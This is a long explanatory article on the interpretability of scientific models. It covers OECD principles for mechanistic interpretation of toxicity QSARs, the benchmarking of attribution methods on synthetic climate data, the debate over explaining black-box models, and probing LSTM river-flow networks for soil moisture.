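The experts had practical reasons to be flexible. The OECD's *Report from the Expert Group on (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationships* (2004) records that some of the work's coordinators worried that regulators would treat the principles as mandatory and reject most models. The new wording also seems easier to satisfy than the old, since a developer can add a mechanistic interpretation to a finished model but can't easily add a mechanistic basis.

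There is also a scientific reason. Modellers develop a QSAR over many rounds, changing the training chemicals and the inputs as they test hypotheses. The OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2007) explains that a useful model may lack an interpretation because it is at an early stage, or because nobody has yet compiled the literature on the mechanism.

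A developer who cannot offer a mechanism faces few consequences. In its notes to the principles, the OECD accepts that a mechanistic interpretation is sometimes scientifically impossible, and that one model may have several. A model without one may still be useful to a regulator. The OECD expects the developer to consider whether a mechanism could connect the inputs to the endpoint, and to document any connection. Anyone who cannot fill in a field of the Institute for Health and Consumer Protection's *QSAR Model Reporting Format* (2008), the EU's template for describing a model, can enter "no information available".

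### Interpretations made before and after modelling

The OECD calls a mechanistic interpretation a priori when the developer chooses inputs before modelling because of their known or expected role in the effect. It calls the interpretation a posteriori when the developer keeps whichever inputs fit the data best and then, after modelling, looks for a reason why they should matter.

The OECD illustrates the a priori approach with a 1982 model of skin sensitisation, the process by which a chemical causes an allergy. Its developers started from the idea that a sensitiser has to bind to proteins in the skin, so they built an index from the chemical's dose, how readily it dissolves in fat, and how fast it reacts with a stand-in for protein.

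An equation from 1992 shows how an interpretation made after fitting can come out incomplete. It predicts how strongly 88 aromatic amines, a family of ring-shaped compounds, cause mutations in bacteria:

log(potency) = 1.08 log P + 1.28 HOMO − 0.73 LUMO + 1.46 I + 7.20

Here P measures solubility in fat, HOMO and LUMO are the energies of two electron orbitals, and I is 1 for molecules with three or more fused rings and 0 for the rest. The positive HOMO coefficient made sense, because molecules with a higher HOMO energy are easier to oxidise, so the body should convert them into an active form more easily. Nobody had a simple explanation for the negative LUMO coefficient. The equation nevertheless accounted for about 81 per cent of the variation in potency.

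The order matters because an interpretation made in advance can turn out to be wrong. If the skin model had fitted best with reactive chemicals as the weaker sensitisers, its developers would have had to doubt the mechanism. A modeller who starts with hundreds of inputs and keeps the best few can often find a plausible reason for each one afterwards. The OECD considers a mechanistic basis unlikely if a model needs dozens of inputs for a single prediction.

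### What an assessor checks

The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) turns the principles into checklists. An assessor marks each item as fulfilled, not fulfilled, not documented or not applicable. One item covers the model's mechanism, and another covers the mechanism behind each prediction.

When evaluating a model, the assessor judges whether the proposed mechanistic interpretation is plausible. If the model works by finding fragments of a chemical's structure, the developer can explain how each fragment reacts or interacts with molecules in the body. If the model is an equation, the developer can explain what each input means physically and link it to a way chemicals cause harm. The developer should also state whether the interpretation came before or after the modelling. In her training slides, *The New OECD (Q)SAR Assessment Framework*, Tcheremenskaia adds that literature references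 can support an interpretation. She also reminds assessors that an interpretation is optional, though having one makes acceptance easier when scientists already know the mechanism.

Checking a single prediction is more demanding, because the assessor compares it with what chemists know about that substance. If a model classes a chemical as a non-sensitiser but the chemical is known to bind to proteins, the OECD expects an additional explanation before anyone relies on the result. The same applies if the body converts a seemingly harmless substance into a hazardous one, since the model may have considered only the original molecule.

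A prediction can be acceptable without a mechanistic explanation. Each item has a weight, which authorities can change, and an uncertainty of low, medium or high. An item that is unfulfilled or undocumented counts as highly uncertain unless someone justifies the gap. An acceptable prediction should generally have no more than medium uncertainty on the high-weight items, but gaps on the others may be tolerable. An authority that gives mechanism a high weight could therefore reject a prediction with no known mechanism that another authority accepts.

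### A fish equation and its machine-learning rivals

A QSAR for fish toxicity shows the principles working at their best. In an annex to the 2004 report, the toxicologist Mark Cronin applied the Setúbal version of the principles to an equation that the EU recommended for estimating toxicity to the fathead minnow, a small freshwater fish. In the form that Cronin preferred, it reads:

log(1/LC50) = 0.846 log Kow + 1.39

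LC50 is the concentration, in moles per litre, that kills half the fish within 96 hours. Kow is the ratio of how much of a chemical dissolves in octanol, an oily alcohol that stands in for fat, to how much dissolves in water. A chemical with ten times the Kow is about seven times as toxic, since 10 to the power 0.846 is about 7.

For hexanol, an industrial alcohol, log Kow is 2.03. The equation gives a log(1/LC50) of 3.11, which is an LC50 of roughly 80 milligrams per litre. The measured value is about 98. This is an easy test, because hexanol was one of the 58 chemicals used to fit the equation. On 20 others, Cronin found predictions accurate to within about 0.64 log units, or about a factor of four in either direction.

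In this mechanism, called non-polar narcosis, molecules that dissolve readily in fat build up in the membranes of the fish's cells, and this build-up harms the fish. Scientists established this separately from the equation, partly by recording how the breathing and circulation of rainbow trout responded to different chemicals.

A user who knows the mechanism can also tell when not to use the equation. Phenols typically act by a different mechanism, polar narcosis, which has its own equation: log(1/LC50) = 0.65 log Kow + 2.29. For a phenol with a log Kow of 1.5, the non-polar equation would understate the toxicity about fourfold. The value 1.5 is well within the range of the training data (−1.24 to 5.13), so checking the input alone would not reveal the error, just as it did not for the snowmelt model at a May temperature of 5 °C. A chemist who knows the mechanism would see from the phenol's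 structure that the non-polar equation does not apply.

Cronin also examined a commercial program, MultiCASE, that predicts the same endpoint. It breaks molecules into fragments and searches 675 test results for fragments associated with toxicity. It found 39 of them, as well as a baseline trend with a slope of 0.85 against log Kow, almost the same as in the narcosis equation. Its developers worked hard to match the fragments to mechanisms, and many of the matches are recognisable. However, they had published only 13 of the fragments and none of the training data, so Cronin could not define the program's domain and judged its mechanistic basis reasonable but not fully transparent.

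The closest well-documented comparison for machine learning uses a different organism, the single-celled freshwater *Tetrahymena pyriformis*. Belfield and colleagues trained six kinds of model, including a random forest and two neural networks, to predict how strongly 1,995 substances inhibit its growth. They began with 1,441 inputs per molecule and removed the uninformative and redundant ones. After manual tuning, the random forest had 490 decision trees. The larger neural network had two hidden layers of 750 nodes each, with 562,500 weights between those layers alone, compared with two coefficients in the fish equation.

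| OECD principle | Fish equation | Random forest and neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Defined endpoint | Met: death of half the minnows in 96 hours | Met: growth of the organism halved over 40 hours |
| Unambiguous algorithm | Met: one line of arithmetic | Disputed: public code can be rerun, but nobody can follow the calculation by eye |
| Domain of applicability | Met: non-polar narcotics with log Kow from −1.24 to 5.13 | Not met: no domain defined, though the range of each input can be recovered |
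| Fit and predictive power | Met: r² of 0.94 on 58 chemicals and 0.92 on 20 others | Met at least in part: cross-validation on held-out chemicals and a check for overfitting |
| Mechanistic interpretation | Met, before modelling | Possible only after modelling, and not evident from the model's structure |

The equation does better on paper partly because it covers only chemicals with one mechanism, while the *Tetrahymena* models were trained on a large and varied set. According to the OECD, modellers who widen a QSAR's coverage usually give up some mechanistic relevance.

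The second principle is less of an obstacle to machine learning than it looks. The OECD notes that an assessor with access to the software can reproduce a prediction even without a full description of the algorithm, and may decide that this is enough. Belfield and colleagues report that people commonly think machine learning models violate the principle, and that regulators have been reluctant to accept them broadly.

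The fifth principle is harder to satisfy. The OECD observed in 2007 that a neural network's architecture does not generally correspond in any obvious way to a mechanism of toxicity. It made an exception for Kohonen networks, which place similar chemicals close together on a map, so that a user can guess a new chemical's mechanism from its neighbours.

Belfield, Basiri and colleagues (2025) later assessed the same six models in *Moving towards making (quantitative) structure-activity relationships ((Q)SARs) for toxicity-related endpoints*, using 20 criteria for whether other people can find, access, combine and reuse them. The models met eleven criteria, partly met three and failed six. They had no permanent identifier, licence or defined domain. Uploading them to QsarDB, a public database, fixed several of these problems. The team had chosen the models partly because their mechanistic interpretability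 was comparatively well understood, but did not grade them on mechanism. Machine-learning QSARs can therefore fall short for reasons that have little to do with opacity.

### Do attribution scores count as an interpretation?

Developers increasingly offer attribution scores as explanations of their models. *VenomPred 2.0*, for instance, describes a toxicity platform that uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among inputs. The platform highlights the parts of a molecule that contributed most to a prediction of toxicity. *Advances in Cytotoxicity Testing*, a 2025 review, presents such methods as a way to increase confidence in predictions by linking them to substructures or biological pathways.

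No regulator appears to have ruled on whether this satisfies the fifth principle. The OECD's 2023 guidance applies to any modelling technique, but it describes acceptable interpretations only for fragment-based models and equations and does not mention attribution. Its wording suggests that scores alone would fall short. A highlighted fragment indicates what the model relied on, but someone still has to explain how that fragment harms a cell. The scores help when the fragment is a known protein-binding group, because the explanation is then easy. If the fragment is an unremarkable stretch of carbon atoms, the assessor learns only that the model relies on it.

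Many measures of a molecule are correlated, which can also make attributions misleading. Belfield and colleagues made reduced versions of their data by dropping one input from each closely correlated pair and keeping the one more strongly related to toxicity. This is sensible for prediction, but an attribution method can then credit only the input that was kept, even if the dropped one is the real cause. An assessor could therefore accept a plausible explanation of the remaining input's role that is wrong about the biology.

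Even a correct account of how a chemical causes toxicity would not be a mechanistic explanation of the model. This hardly matters for the fish equation, because anyone can see the whole calculation. To explain a network mechanistically, a developer would have to find where it represents something like reactivity with proteins, change that representation and check whether the predicted toxicity changes as expected. The OECD's checklists don't include such a test.

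### Relaxing the principle or keeping it

One argument for relaxing the principle is that models can be useful without meeting the OECD's standards. EPA uses ECOSAR, which sorts chemicals into classes and applies a separate QSAR to each. Dutch researchers evaluated it in 2003 and found 96 of its 123 models lacking under the principles, yet the OECD reports that the system made accurate and useful predictions. The case is weaker evidence about mechanism than it first appears, because most of ECOSAR's equations use log Kow, which has a well-understood link to toxicity, and one of the system's main shortcomings was confidential data.

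A better argument against the principle is that nobody knows the mechanism for some kinds of harm. Requiring one would leave regulators without a model for the harms they otherwise know least about, or would encourage developers to invent an explanation. The qualifier "if possible" already avoids most of this problem, and removing the principle would do little for developers except let them leave a field on a form blank.

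The case for keeping the rule is strongest where a prediction replaces a test. Unlike a weather forecaster, a regulator who accepts a QSAR result instead of a fish test may never find out whether the prediction was right. Knowing the mechanism is then one of the few independent checks available, and the phenol example shows that it can catch errors that a check on the range of inputs would miss. The OECD's *Fundamental And Guiding Principles For (Q)SAR Analysis Of Chemical Carcinogens* also gives mechanism a critical role in improving the models.

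Developers can build some of that knowledge into machine learning from the start. Khafagy, Abu Lila and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint aware and uncertainty informed QSAR modeling of Tetrahymena pyriformis toxicity*, use monotonicity constraints, which force a model's output to move in only one direction as a given input rises. Such a constraint could, for example, prevent predicted toxicity from falling as fat solubility increases. The developer would have to justify the constraint in advance, so it is closer to an a priori interpretation than attribution scores are. However, it governs only the overall relation between input and output.

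Regulators could instead judge a model by its performance, by testing a random sample of the chemicals it has cleared, much as American water utilities inspect a sample of their pipes. But a convincing sample would take hundreds of tests, and each would use animals that the model was meant to spare.

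## Attribution maps tested on climate problems with known answers

Climate scientists, like toxicologists, often explain neural networks with attribution methods. The networks' inputs are usually values at grid points on a globe, so the attribution scores form a map, and scientists can check whether the highlighted regions make physical sense. Because a map can look sensible and still be wrong about what the network did, researchers have built artificial problems to test the methods, in which they know how much each input contributed to the answer.

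### Two explanations of one prediction

In 2021 Labe and Barnes trained a network to identify the decade from a map of one year's temperatures around the world. An attribution method showed that the network relied mainly on the North Atlantic, the Southern Ocean and Southeast Asia. The North Atlantic was a plausible clue, because part of it cools in climate simulations while most of the planet warms.

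In *Finding the right XAI method*, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) trained two networks on the same task, using 40 simulations of 1920 to 2080. They applied two attribution methods to one network's prediction for a map of 2068. In some areas the methods gave opposite signs, so a region that supported the predicted decade on one map counted against it on the other. The close-up maps of the North Atlantic also differed.

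### How the methods assign credit

The methods disagree partly because they define credit differently. In the snowmelt example, suppose a model receives the temperature T (in °C) and the remaining snow S (in mm), and correctly gives the day's melt in millimetres as the smaller of 2T and S. On a day at 5 °C with 6 mm of snow left, the melt is 6 mm. In the formulas below, F is the model's output and xᵢ is the value of input i.

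The **gradient** is ∂F/∂xᵢ, the change in output for a small change in one input. An extra millimetre of snow would add a millimetre of melt, and a slightly warmer day would add nothing, so the gradient is 1 for snow and 0 for temperature. It measures sensitivity, in units of output per unit of input, rather than a share of the 6 mm. Smooth gradient, a variant, averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added.

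**Input-times-gradient** multiplies each input by its gradient, xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ, which attributes 6 mm to snow and none to temperature. It assumes that the slope at the actual input stays the same down to an input of zero.

**Integrated gradients** drops that assumption. The user picks a baseline b, which is an input to compare with, and the method averages the gradient along a straight line from b to x:

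creditᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the line

When the baseline is zero degrees and no snow, S stays below 2T along the path, so snow again gets credit for all 6 mm. The credits always add up to F(x) − F(b), a property called completeness.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) starts with the output and works backwards. Each neuron divides its credit among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they sent:

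Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the value of neuron i times the weight connecting it to neuron j, zⱼ is the total arriving at j, and Rⱼ is the credit already assigned to j. Two neurons are enough to compute the melt. The first holds 2T, which is 10. The second holds 2T − S, or zero if that is negative, which is 4 here. The output is the first minus the second. Going backwards, the first neuron gets a credit of 10 and the second −4. The first passes its 10 to temperature. The second had received 10 from temperature and −6 from snow, so it splits its −4 into −10 for temperature and 6 for snow. Temperature ends with 0 and snow with 6.

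That version is called the z-rule. A popular alternative, the α1β0 rule, counts only positive contributions. In the melt network, it leaves out the second neuron and attributes all 6 mm to temperature.

**Shapley values**, which VenomPred 2.0 uses to explain toxicity predictions, treat the inputs as players who join a game one at a time, and average what each adds over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ_A [ |A|! (M − |A| − 1)! / M! ] × [ F(A with i) − F(A) ]

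M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group A that excludes i. F(A) is the output when the inputs in A have their real values and the others stay at the baseline. Neither warmth nor snow produces any melt alone, so whichever is added second contributes all 6 mm, and each input's average contribution is 3 mm. A climate network has too many groups to try, so Deep SHAP approximates the values by computing them for small pieces of the network and passing them backwards through it.

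**Occlusion** sets one input to zero and records how far the output falls. Setting either input to zero stops all 6 mm of melt, so occlusion credits each input with 6 mm, and the credits add up to twice the melt.

| Method | Credit to temperature | Credit to snow |
|---|---|---|
| Input-times-gradient | 0 mm | 6 mm |
| Integrated gradients, from zero | 0 mm | 6 mm |
| LRP, z-rule | 0 mm | 6 mm |
| LRP, α1β0 rule | 6 mm | 0 mm |
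| Shapley values, from zero | 3 mm | 3 mm |
| Occlusion | 6 mm | 6 mm |

All these figures follow correctly from their definitions. A hydrologist who wants to know what limited the melt would prefer the first three rows. The Shapley split also makes sense, because without warmth there would have been no melt. The α1β0 result is hard to defend, since it gives the limiting input no credit.

### Choosing a baseline

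Even a single method can give different answers depending on the baseline it uses for comparison. For example, if y = 3x and x is a sea temperature of 28 °C, the method attributes 84 to the temperature when the baseline is 0 °C. It attributes 3 when the baseline is 27 °C, perhaps the usual temperature for the season. Both answers are correct, because the first explains why y is 84 instead of 0, and the second explains why it is 84 instead of 81.

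In a linear model, the credit for each input is its weight times its distance from the baseline, wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ). Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) point out in *Carefully choose the baseline* that geoscientists typically don't discuss the baseline when they publish attribution maps. Some methods also fix the baseline implicitly. For example, input-times-gradient and standard LRP use a baseline of zero.

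To show how much this matters, the team trained a small network on 70 simulations of the climate from 1850 to 2100 and tested it on 10 others. The network estimated the global average temperature, with natural variability removed, from a map of one year's temperatures. Its average error was about 0.07 °C. It estimated 15.4 °C for a simulated map of 2022, and the team explained that estimate against four baselines.

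| Baseline | Output for the baseline | Credit to divide | Regions with the most credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | about 0 °C | 15.4 °C | Most of the globe between 55°S and 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
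| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

A planner interested in warming would learn little from the first row, which mostly shows that the tropics are warm. It also depends on the network's output for a planet at 0 °C everywhere, an input nothing like its training data. The second row is more useful. In it, the high latitudes receive almost no attribution, although they warm strongly in the simulation. Mamalakis and colleagues suspect that temperatures there vary too much from year to year to be a reliable sign of warming. The map therefore shows which regions the network used to detect warming, and these aren't necessarily the regions that warmed most.

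Integrated gradients and Deep SHAP gave nearly identical maps whenever they shared a baseline. Some apparent disagreements between methods may therefore come from comparing different baselines, although in the melt example the methods disagreed even with a shared baseline. This network was small and its task close to linear, which probably made the two methods more likely to agree.

### A million synthetic ocean maps

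With real climate data, nobody knows the correct attribution, so Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021) used synthetic data in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*. They generated a million random maps of sea-surface temperature anomalies (departures from normal) at 458 grid points, with nearby and distant points correlated as they are in monthly observations.

The team then invented a rule that turned each map into one number, standing for something like rainfall in a distant region:

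F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

Each C is a curve made of straight segments joined at five break points, and it equals zero when the anomaly is zero. Neighbouring points have similar curves. A curve can bend, so a warm anomaly may have a stronger effect than an equally large cold one, as with El Niño and La Niña in the real Pacific. Because the rule only adds the curves' values together, the true contribution of point i to any output is Cᵢ(xᵢ), measured from a baseline of zero.

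A network with six hidden layers learned the rule from 900,000 of the maps. On the other 100,000, it explained just over 99 per cent of the variance in the output, while a linear regression explained 65 per cent. A fair test required this accuracy, because a network that had learned a different rule would have had different correct attributions.

The team scored each attribution map by its correlation with the true map, where 1 is a perfect match. Input-times-gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and the LRP z-rule all averaged about 0.8. The gradient and smooth gradient averaged about zero, so a scientist who reads a gradient map as a map of contributions will learn almost nothing about them. The low score doesn't make the gradient a bad measure of sensitivity.

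The α1β0 rule had a more misleading fault. It passes the sign of the output back to every input, so a positive prediction yields a map with no negative regions. In one example the Atlantic had lowered the output, but the α1β0 map showed the whole ocean raising it. Even when the team ignored signs, the map's correlation with the ground truth was only 0.58.

The benchmark can't fully show why the attribution maps scored only 0.8 when the network was 99 per cent accurate. The methods may have misrepresented the network, or the network may have divided credit among the inputs differently from the true rule. The second can easily happen when neighbouring points warm and cool together, because either one predicts almost as well as the other. The linear regression shows that this kind of error is possible. Input-times-gradient is exact for a linear model, so it represented the regression perfectly,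 but its maps still scored only about 0.55 on average against the truth, entirely because the regression had learned the wrong rule.

### Shapes, shifted pixels and atmospheric rivers

The ranking changed when the team moved to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image to detect shapes. In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) generated 500,000 images containing circular and square outlines and trained a network to decide which shape covered more pixels, which it did correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. The true attribution is again known, because every pixel in a square counts towards "square" and every pixel in a circle counts against it.

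| Method | Ocean maps (average) | Shapes (example images) |
|---|---|---|
| Input-times-gradient, LRP z-rule | about 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Integrated gradients | about 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Occlusion | about 0.8 | not tested |
| Deep SHAP | not tested | 0.5–0.6 |
| LRP, α1β0 rule | 0.58 in one example, ignoring sign | 0.1–0.2 |
| LRP, composite rule | not tested | 0.8–0.9 |

The composite rule applies α1β0 in the convolutional layers and the z-rule in the later layers. It keeps the signs of the attributions and avoids much of the noise that affects gradients in deep networks, called gradient shattering.

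The team also subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network's first layer to compensate, so every prediction stayed the same. This is much like converting an input from kelvin to Celsius. The pixels inside the shapes were now zero, so methods that multiply by the input assigned them zero attribution, and several maps showed only the edges of the shapes. Deep SHAP and the plain gradient were unaffected. With some methods, a change of units can therefore greatly alter the attribution map even when it doesn't affect the model's predictions.

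A second network had the more realistic task of counting atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of moist air) in simulated weather. It was trained on only 2,370 images and was right 62 per cent of the time. It was almost twice as deep as the shapes network, and its gradient-based maps were mostly noise. In one correctly classified example, the composite rule and Deep SHAP highlighted the winds around two rivers that experts had marked. This is encouraging, but Mamalakis and colleagues accept that the experts' labels can't serve as the correct attribution, because a network might find rivers from clues elsewhere on the map.

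AI weather models are much larger than these networks and output whole maps instead of one number. To explain such a model by attribution, a user has to first pick a single output, such as the wind speed at one place five days ahead, and each choice gives a separate attribution map. If gradient shattering also worsens with depth in weather models, the gradient-based methods that did well on the ocean maps could be unreliable for them.

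### Scoring a map without the answer

Bommer and colleagues doubt that a synthetic benchmark gives a true answer for the network itself, because nobody can guarantee that the network works the way the designers' rule does. They propose judging the methods by five properties instead, and tested this on their two decade-predicting networks, one fully connected and one convolutional. To put the results on one scale, they used a skill score borrowed from weather forecasting:

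skill = (method's score − random map's score) / (perfect score − random map's score)

A method no better than a random map gets 0, and a perfect one gets 1.

| Property | Test | Best on the fully connected network | Best on the convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Does the map stay similar when the input changes slightly? | All similar, 0.85–0.93 | LRP composite rule |
| Faithfulness | Does the prediction change when the top-ranked pixels are masked? | Input-times-gradient, integrated gradients, LRP z-rule (up to 0.6) | The same three |
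| Randomization | Does the map change when the network's weights are scrambled? | Gradient-type methods | Gradient-type methods |
| Localization | Do the top pixels fall in a region the user expects? | LRP α1β0 rule, but all low | FusionGrad, a noise-averaged gradient, but all low |
| Complexity | Is the credit concentrated in a few places? | Attribution methods, slightly | Attribution methods except α1β0, slightly |

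No method scored best on every property. The team suggested that scientists decide which properties matter for their task, score the methods on those properties and choose accordingly. For the fully connected network, they chose the LRP z-rule and recommended also using a gradient-type method for a second view.

The five properties don't deserve equal weight. A method that always highlighted the same pixel would be perfectly robust and very simple but explain nothing. Localization is the weakest test because a method scores well by highlighting the region the user already expected to matter. Bommer and colleagues used the North Atlantic as the expected region, and they acknowledge that the low scores may mean they chose the wrong place or size. If the network didn't rely on that region, a faithful map should score badly.

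The tests can also conflict with the benchmarks. The composite rule matched the truth best on the shapes, but Bommer and colleagues found that it produced simpler and more robust but less faithful maps on their convolutional network. The two teams used different networks and measured different things, so both results may be right. A scientist using another network would still have to rerun the tests.

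### What practitioners do when methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most said that methods disagreed if they picked different top inputs, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs.

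The team then measured how much six methods disagreed. One measure was the share of the top k inputs that two methods had in common. On a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same input the same rank less than a tenth of the time. On an image classifier, the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and smooth gradient had a correlation of 0.001. Disagreement tended to be greater for models with more inputs, so it may also be high for climate maps with thousands of grid points.

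In a separate online study, 14 participants said they met such conflicts in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite method, and five had no way of deciding. Only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful. The widely quoted figure that 86 per cent lack a principled approach therefore refers to 12 people, none of whom the team recruited as climate scientists. When participants compared two conflicting explanations, they often chose one because it matched their intuition. This is risky in climate science too, because a researcher could choose an explanation that hides a network's reliance on the wrong region.

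Comparing many methods, as Mamalakis and colleagues recommend, is better than trusting one, but the number of methods that agree doesn't establish which explanation is correct. Input-times-gradient and the LRP z-rule are mathematically equivalent for the most common type of network, so their agreement adds no independent evidence. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control the amount of disagreement during training. This could spare users some confusion, but two methods can still both be wrong when they agree.

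### Should anyone explain a black box?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that explaining black boxes used for high-stakes decisions is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm. She argues that developers should instead build models that people can interpret from the start. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes her proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

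In *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, Oh (2024) replies that scientists have always learned from simplified models that are not strictly true. An explanation can leave things out and still be useful if its users know its limits and test what it suggests. Oh's main example is a network trained on images of pancreas tissue from people with and without type 2 diabetes. Attribution maps showed that the best version of the network relied less on the insulin-producing cells that researchers usually study than on other cells and nerves. The maps also led the researchers to measure how close clusters of hormone-producing cells lay to fat cells. The clusters were closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex and body mass.

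The ocean benchmark gives each side some support. The α1β0 maps fit Rudin's objection that explanations can misrepresent a model, since a scientist reading them would have wrongly concluded that the Atlantic was pushing the output up. But linear regression, the obvious interpretable alternative, predicted less accurately than the network and was a worse guide to the true contributions. A generalised additive model, which is also interpretable, would probably have done very well, because it adds up one fitted curve per input and the synthetic rule is a sum of 458 such curves. If so, nobody could have met Rudin's burden of proof for the network on this problem.

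In real weather, however, inputs interact. Snow and warmth produce melt only together, and a sum of separate curves cannot represent that. The closest interpretable alternative to an AI weather model is a physics-based one, and ECMWF's network outperforms the centre's own physics-based model on many measures. Rudin's rule would then depend on how much accuracy can be lost before it no longer counts as "similar".

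Oh's defence holds up well for the four methods that scored about 0.8, but the testing it requires is hard to do. The benchmark could expose the α1β0 rule's flaws only because its designers knew the correct answers. In the diabetes study, attribution suggested where to look, and measurements on tissue then provided the evidence. A climate scientist who finds that a network relies on the Southern Ocean needs a comparable test, such as a physics-based simulation that changes that ocean's temperature.

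Oh has since narrowed the claim, arguing with Jin in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) that a reliable model and a faithful explanation of it still don't show how the phenomenon works. Reliability is how well the model's outputs match the world, and faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the model. Even if both were perfect, the model could reach its answers differently from nature. The two-neuron melt network, for example, is right for every temperature above zero and every amount of snow, but it calculates how much the warmth could melt and then subtracts the part that the snow can't supply, a subtraction that doesn't happen in a snowfield.

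On this view, attribution can suggest hypotheses about the climate, but scientists then have to support them with theory, experiments or evidence from better-understood systems. Oh and Jin apply the same limit to accounts of a network's internal circuits, although these accounts contain more information about the network than an attribution map does.

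## Streamflow networks and the search for snow and soil moisture inside them

Attribution does not show what a network stores between input and output. A network that predicts today's river flow needs to store some record of past weather, because last week's rain may still be in the soil and January's snow may not reach the river until May. Hydrologists have searched that record for snow and soil moisture, which the networks were not trained to predict.

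### A network with a memory

Most of this work concerns the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It reads the weather over a catchment (the land that drains to a given point on a river) one day at a time, usually for a year, and then outputs the river's flow on the last day. Each day it updates a latent state called the cell state, c, and carries it over to the next day. *Update hydrological states or meteorological forcings?* (2025) gives the equations, which in compact form are:

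- forget gate: f = σ(W₁xₜ + U₁hₜ₋₁ + b₁)
- input gate: i = σ(W₂xₜ + U₂hₜ₋₁ + b₂)
- output gate: o = σ(W₃xₜ + U₃hₜ₋₁ + b₃)
- new information: g = tanh(W₄xₜ + U₄hₜ₋₁ + b₄)
- cell state: cₜ = f × cₜ₋₁ + i × g
- hidden state: hₜ = o × tanh(cₜ)

Here xₜ is the day's weather together with fixed facts about the catchment, such as its slope and soil type. Training sets the weights W, U and b. The function σ maps any number into the range 0 to 1, so each gate controls what fraction of each value passes through, and tanh maps numbers into the range −1 to 1. A final layer turns the hidden state into a river flow.

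The fifth line is close to the equation for a store of water, in which today's contents are the fraction kept from yesterday plus whatever arrives today. If a cell's forget gate stays at 0.95, the cell loses 5 per cent of its contents a day and has half left after about two weeks, much like damp topsoil. At 0.995, half is left after four and a half months, long enough to hold January's snow until spring. The gates also respond to the weather, so a cell can fill during a frost and empty in a thaw. *NeuralHydrology* (2019) notes that memory cells could in theory learn to mimic stores of snow and soil water, and *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning* (2019) likens them to the state of a traditional catchment model. But a cell's value has no units and can be negative, and what leaves a cell does not have to turn up in the river.

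Hydrologists usually score river models by Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

NSE = 1 − Σ(predicted − observed)² / Σ(observed − average observed)²

*MC-LSTM* (Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues, 2021) compared models on 447 US catchments using Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that always predicts the average flow. The LSTM had a median NSE of 0.763. The best process model, which tracks water through named stores using equations that people wrote, had a median of 0.676.

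Google's public Flood Hub uses LSTMs to forecast river floods up to a week ahead, and by 2024 it covered more than 80 countries. Process models are still common in official forecasting. One, SAC-SMA, is at the core of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's ensemble river forecasts, and several countries use another, HBV (Wi and Steinschneider, 2024, *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*). Wi and Steinschneider found few studies that had used LSTMs to project river flow under climate change, though a water manager planning a reservoir would need such projections.

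### Reading soil moisture out of the cell state

In the largest search inside such a network, *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks* (2022), Lees, Reece and colleagues trained one LSTM on 669 British catchments to predict only river flow. Its inputs were precipitation, temperature, 21 fixed catchment attributes and potential evapotranspiration (PET), the water that soil and plants would give off if they never ran short of it.

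The team then froze the network and recorded its 64 cell-state values for every catchment and day. To these they fitted a linear probe, a small model that tries to read a known quantity out of a latent state:

estimated soil moisture = β₁c₁ + β₂c₂ + … + β₆₄c₆₄ + b

Earlier studies had compared individual cells with snow and soil moisture. But a network can spread a quantity over several cells or store it as the difference between two, and a weighted sum of the cells can recover it in either case. The team fitted one set of weights for all of Britain, with a penalty that shrank unhelpful weights towards zero. A simple probe like this is safer than a powerful one, which might calculate soil moisture itself rather than read it from the network.

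The target values came from ERA5-Land, the land component of ERA5, a European reconstruction of past global weather. The median correlations between the probe's estimates and ERA5-Land were 0.85, 0.90 and 0.89 for the top three soil layers, which reach down to one metre, and 0.77 for the layer from one metre to nearly three.

These figures describe rises and falls, which the probe tracked much better than absolute levels. In catchments wetter or drier than the British average, its estimates stayed close to that average. A small nonlinear probe reduced this error, so the cell state probably contains information about how wet each catchment usually is. However, a more flexible probe is also more likely to find something that the network doesn't represent.

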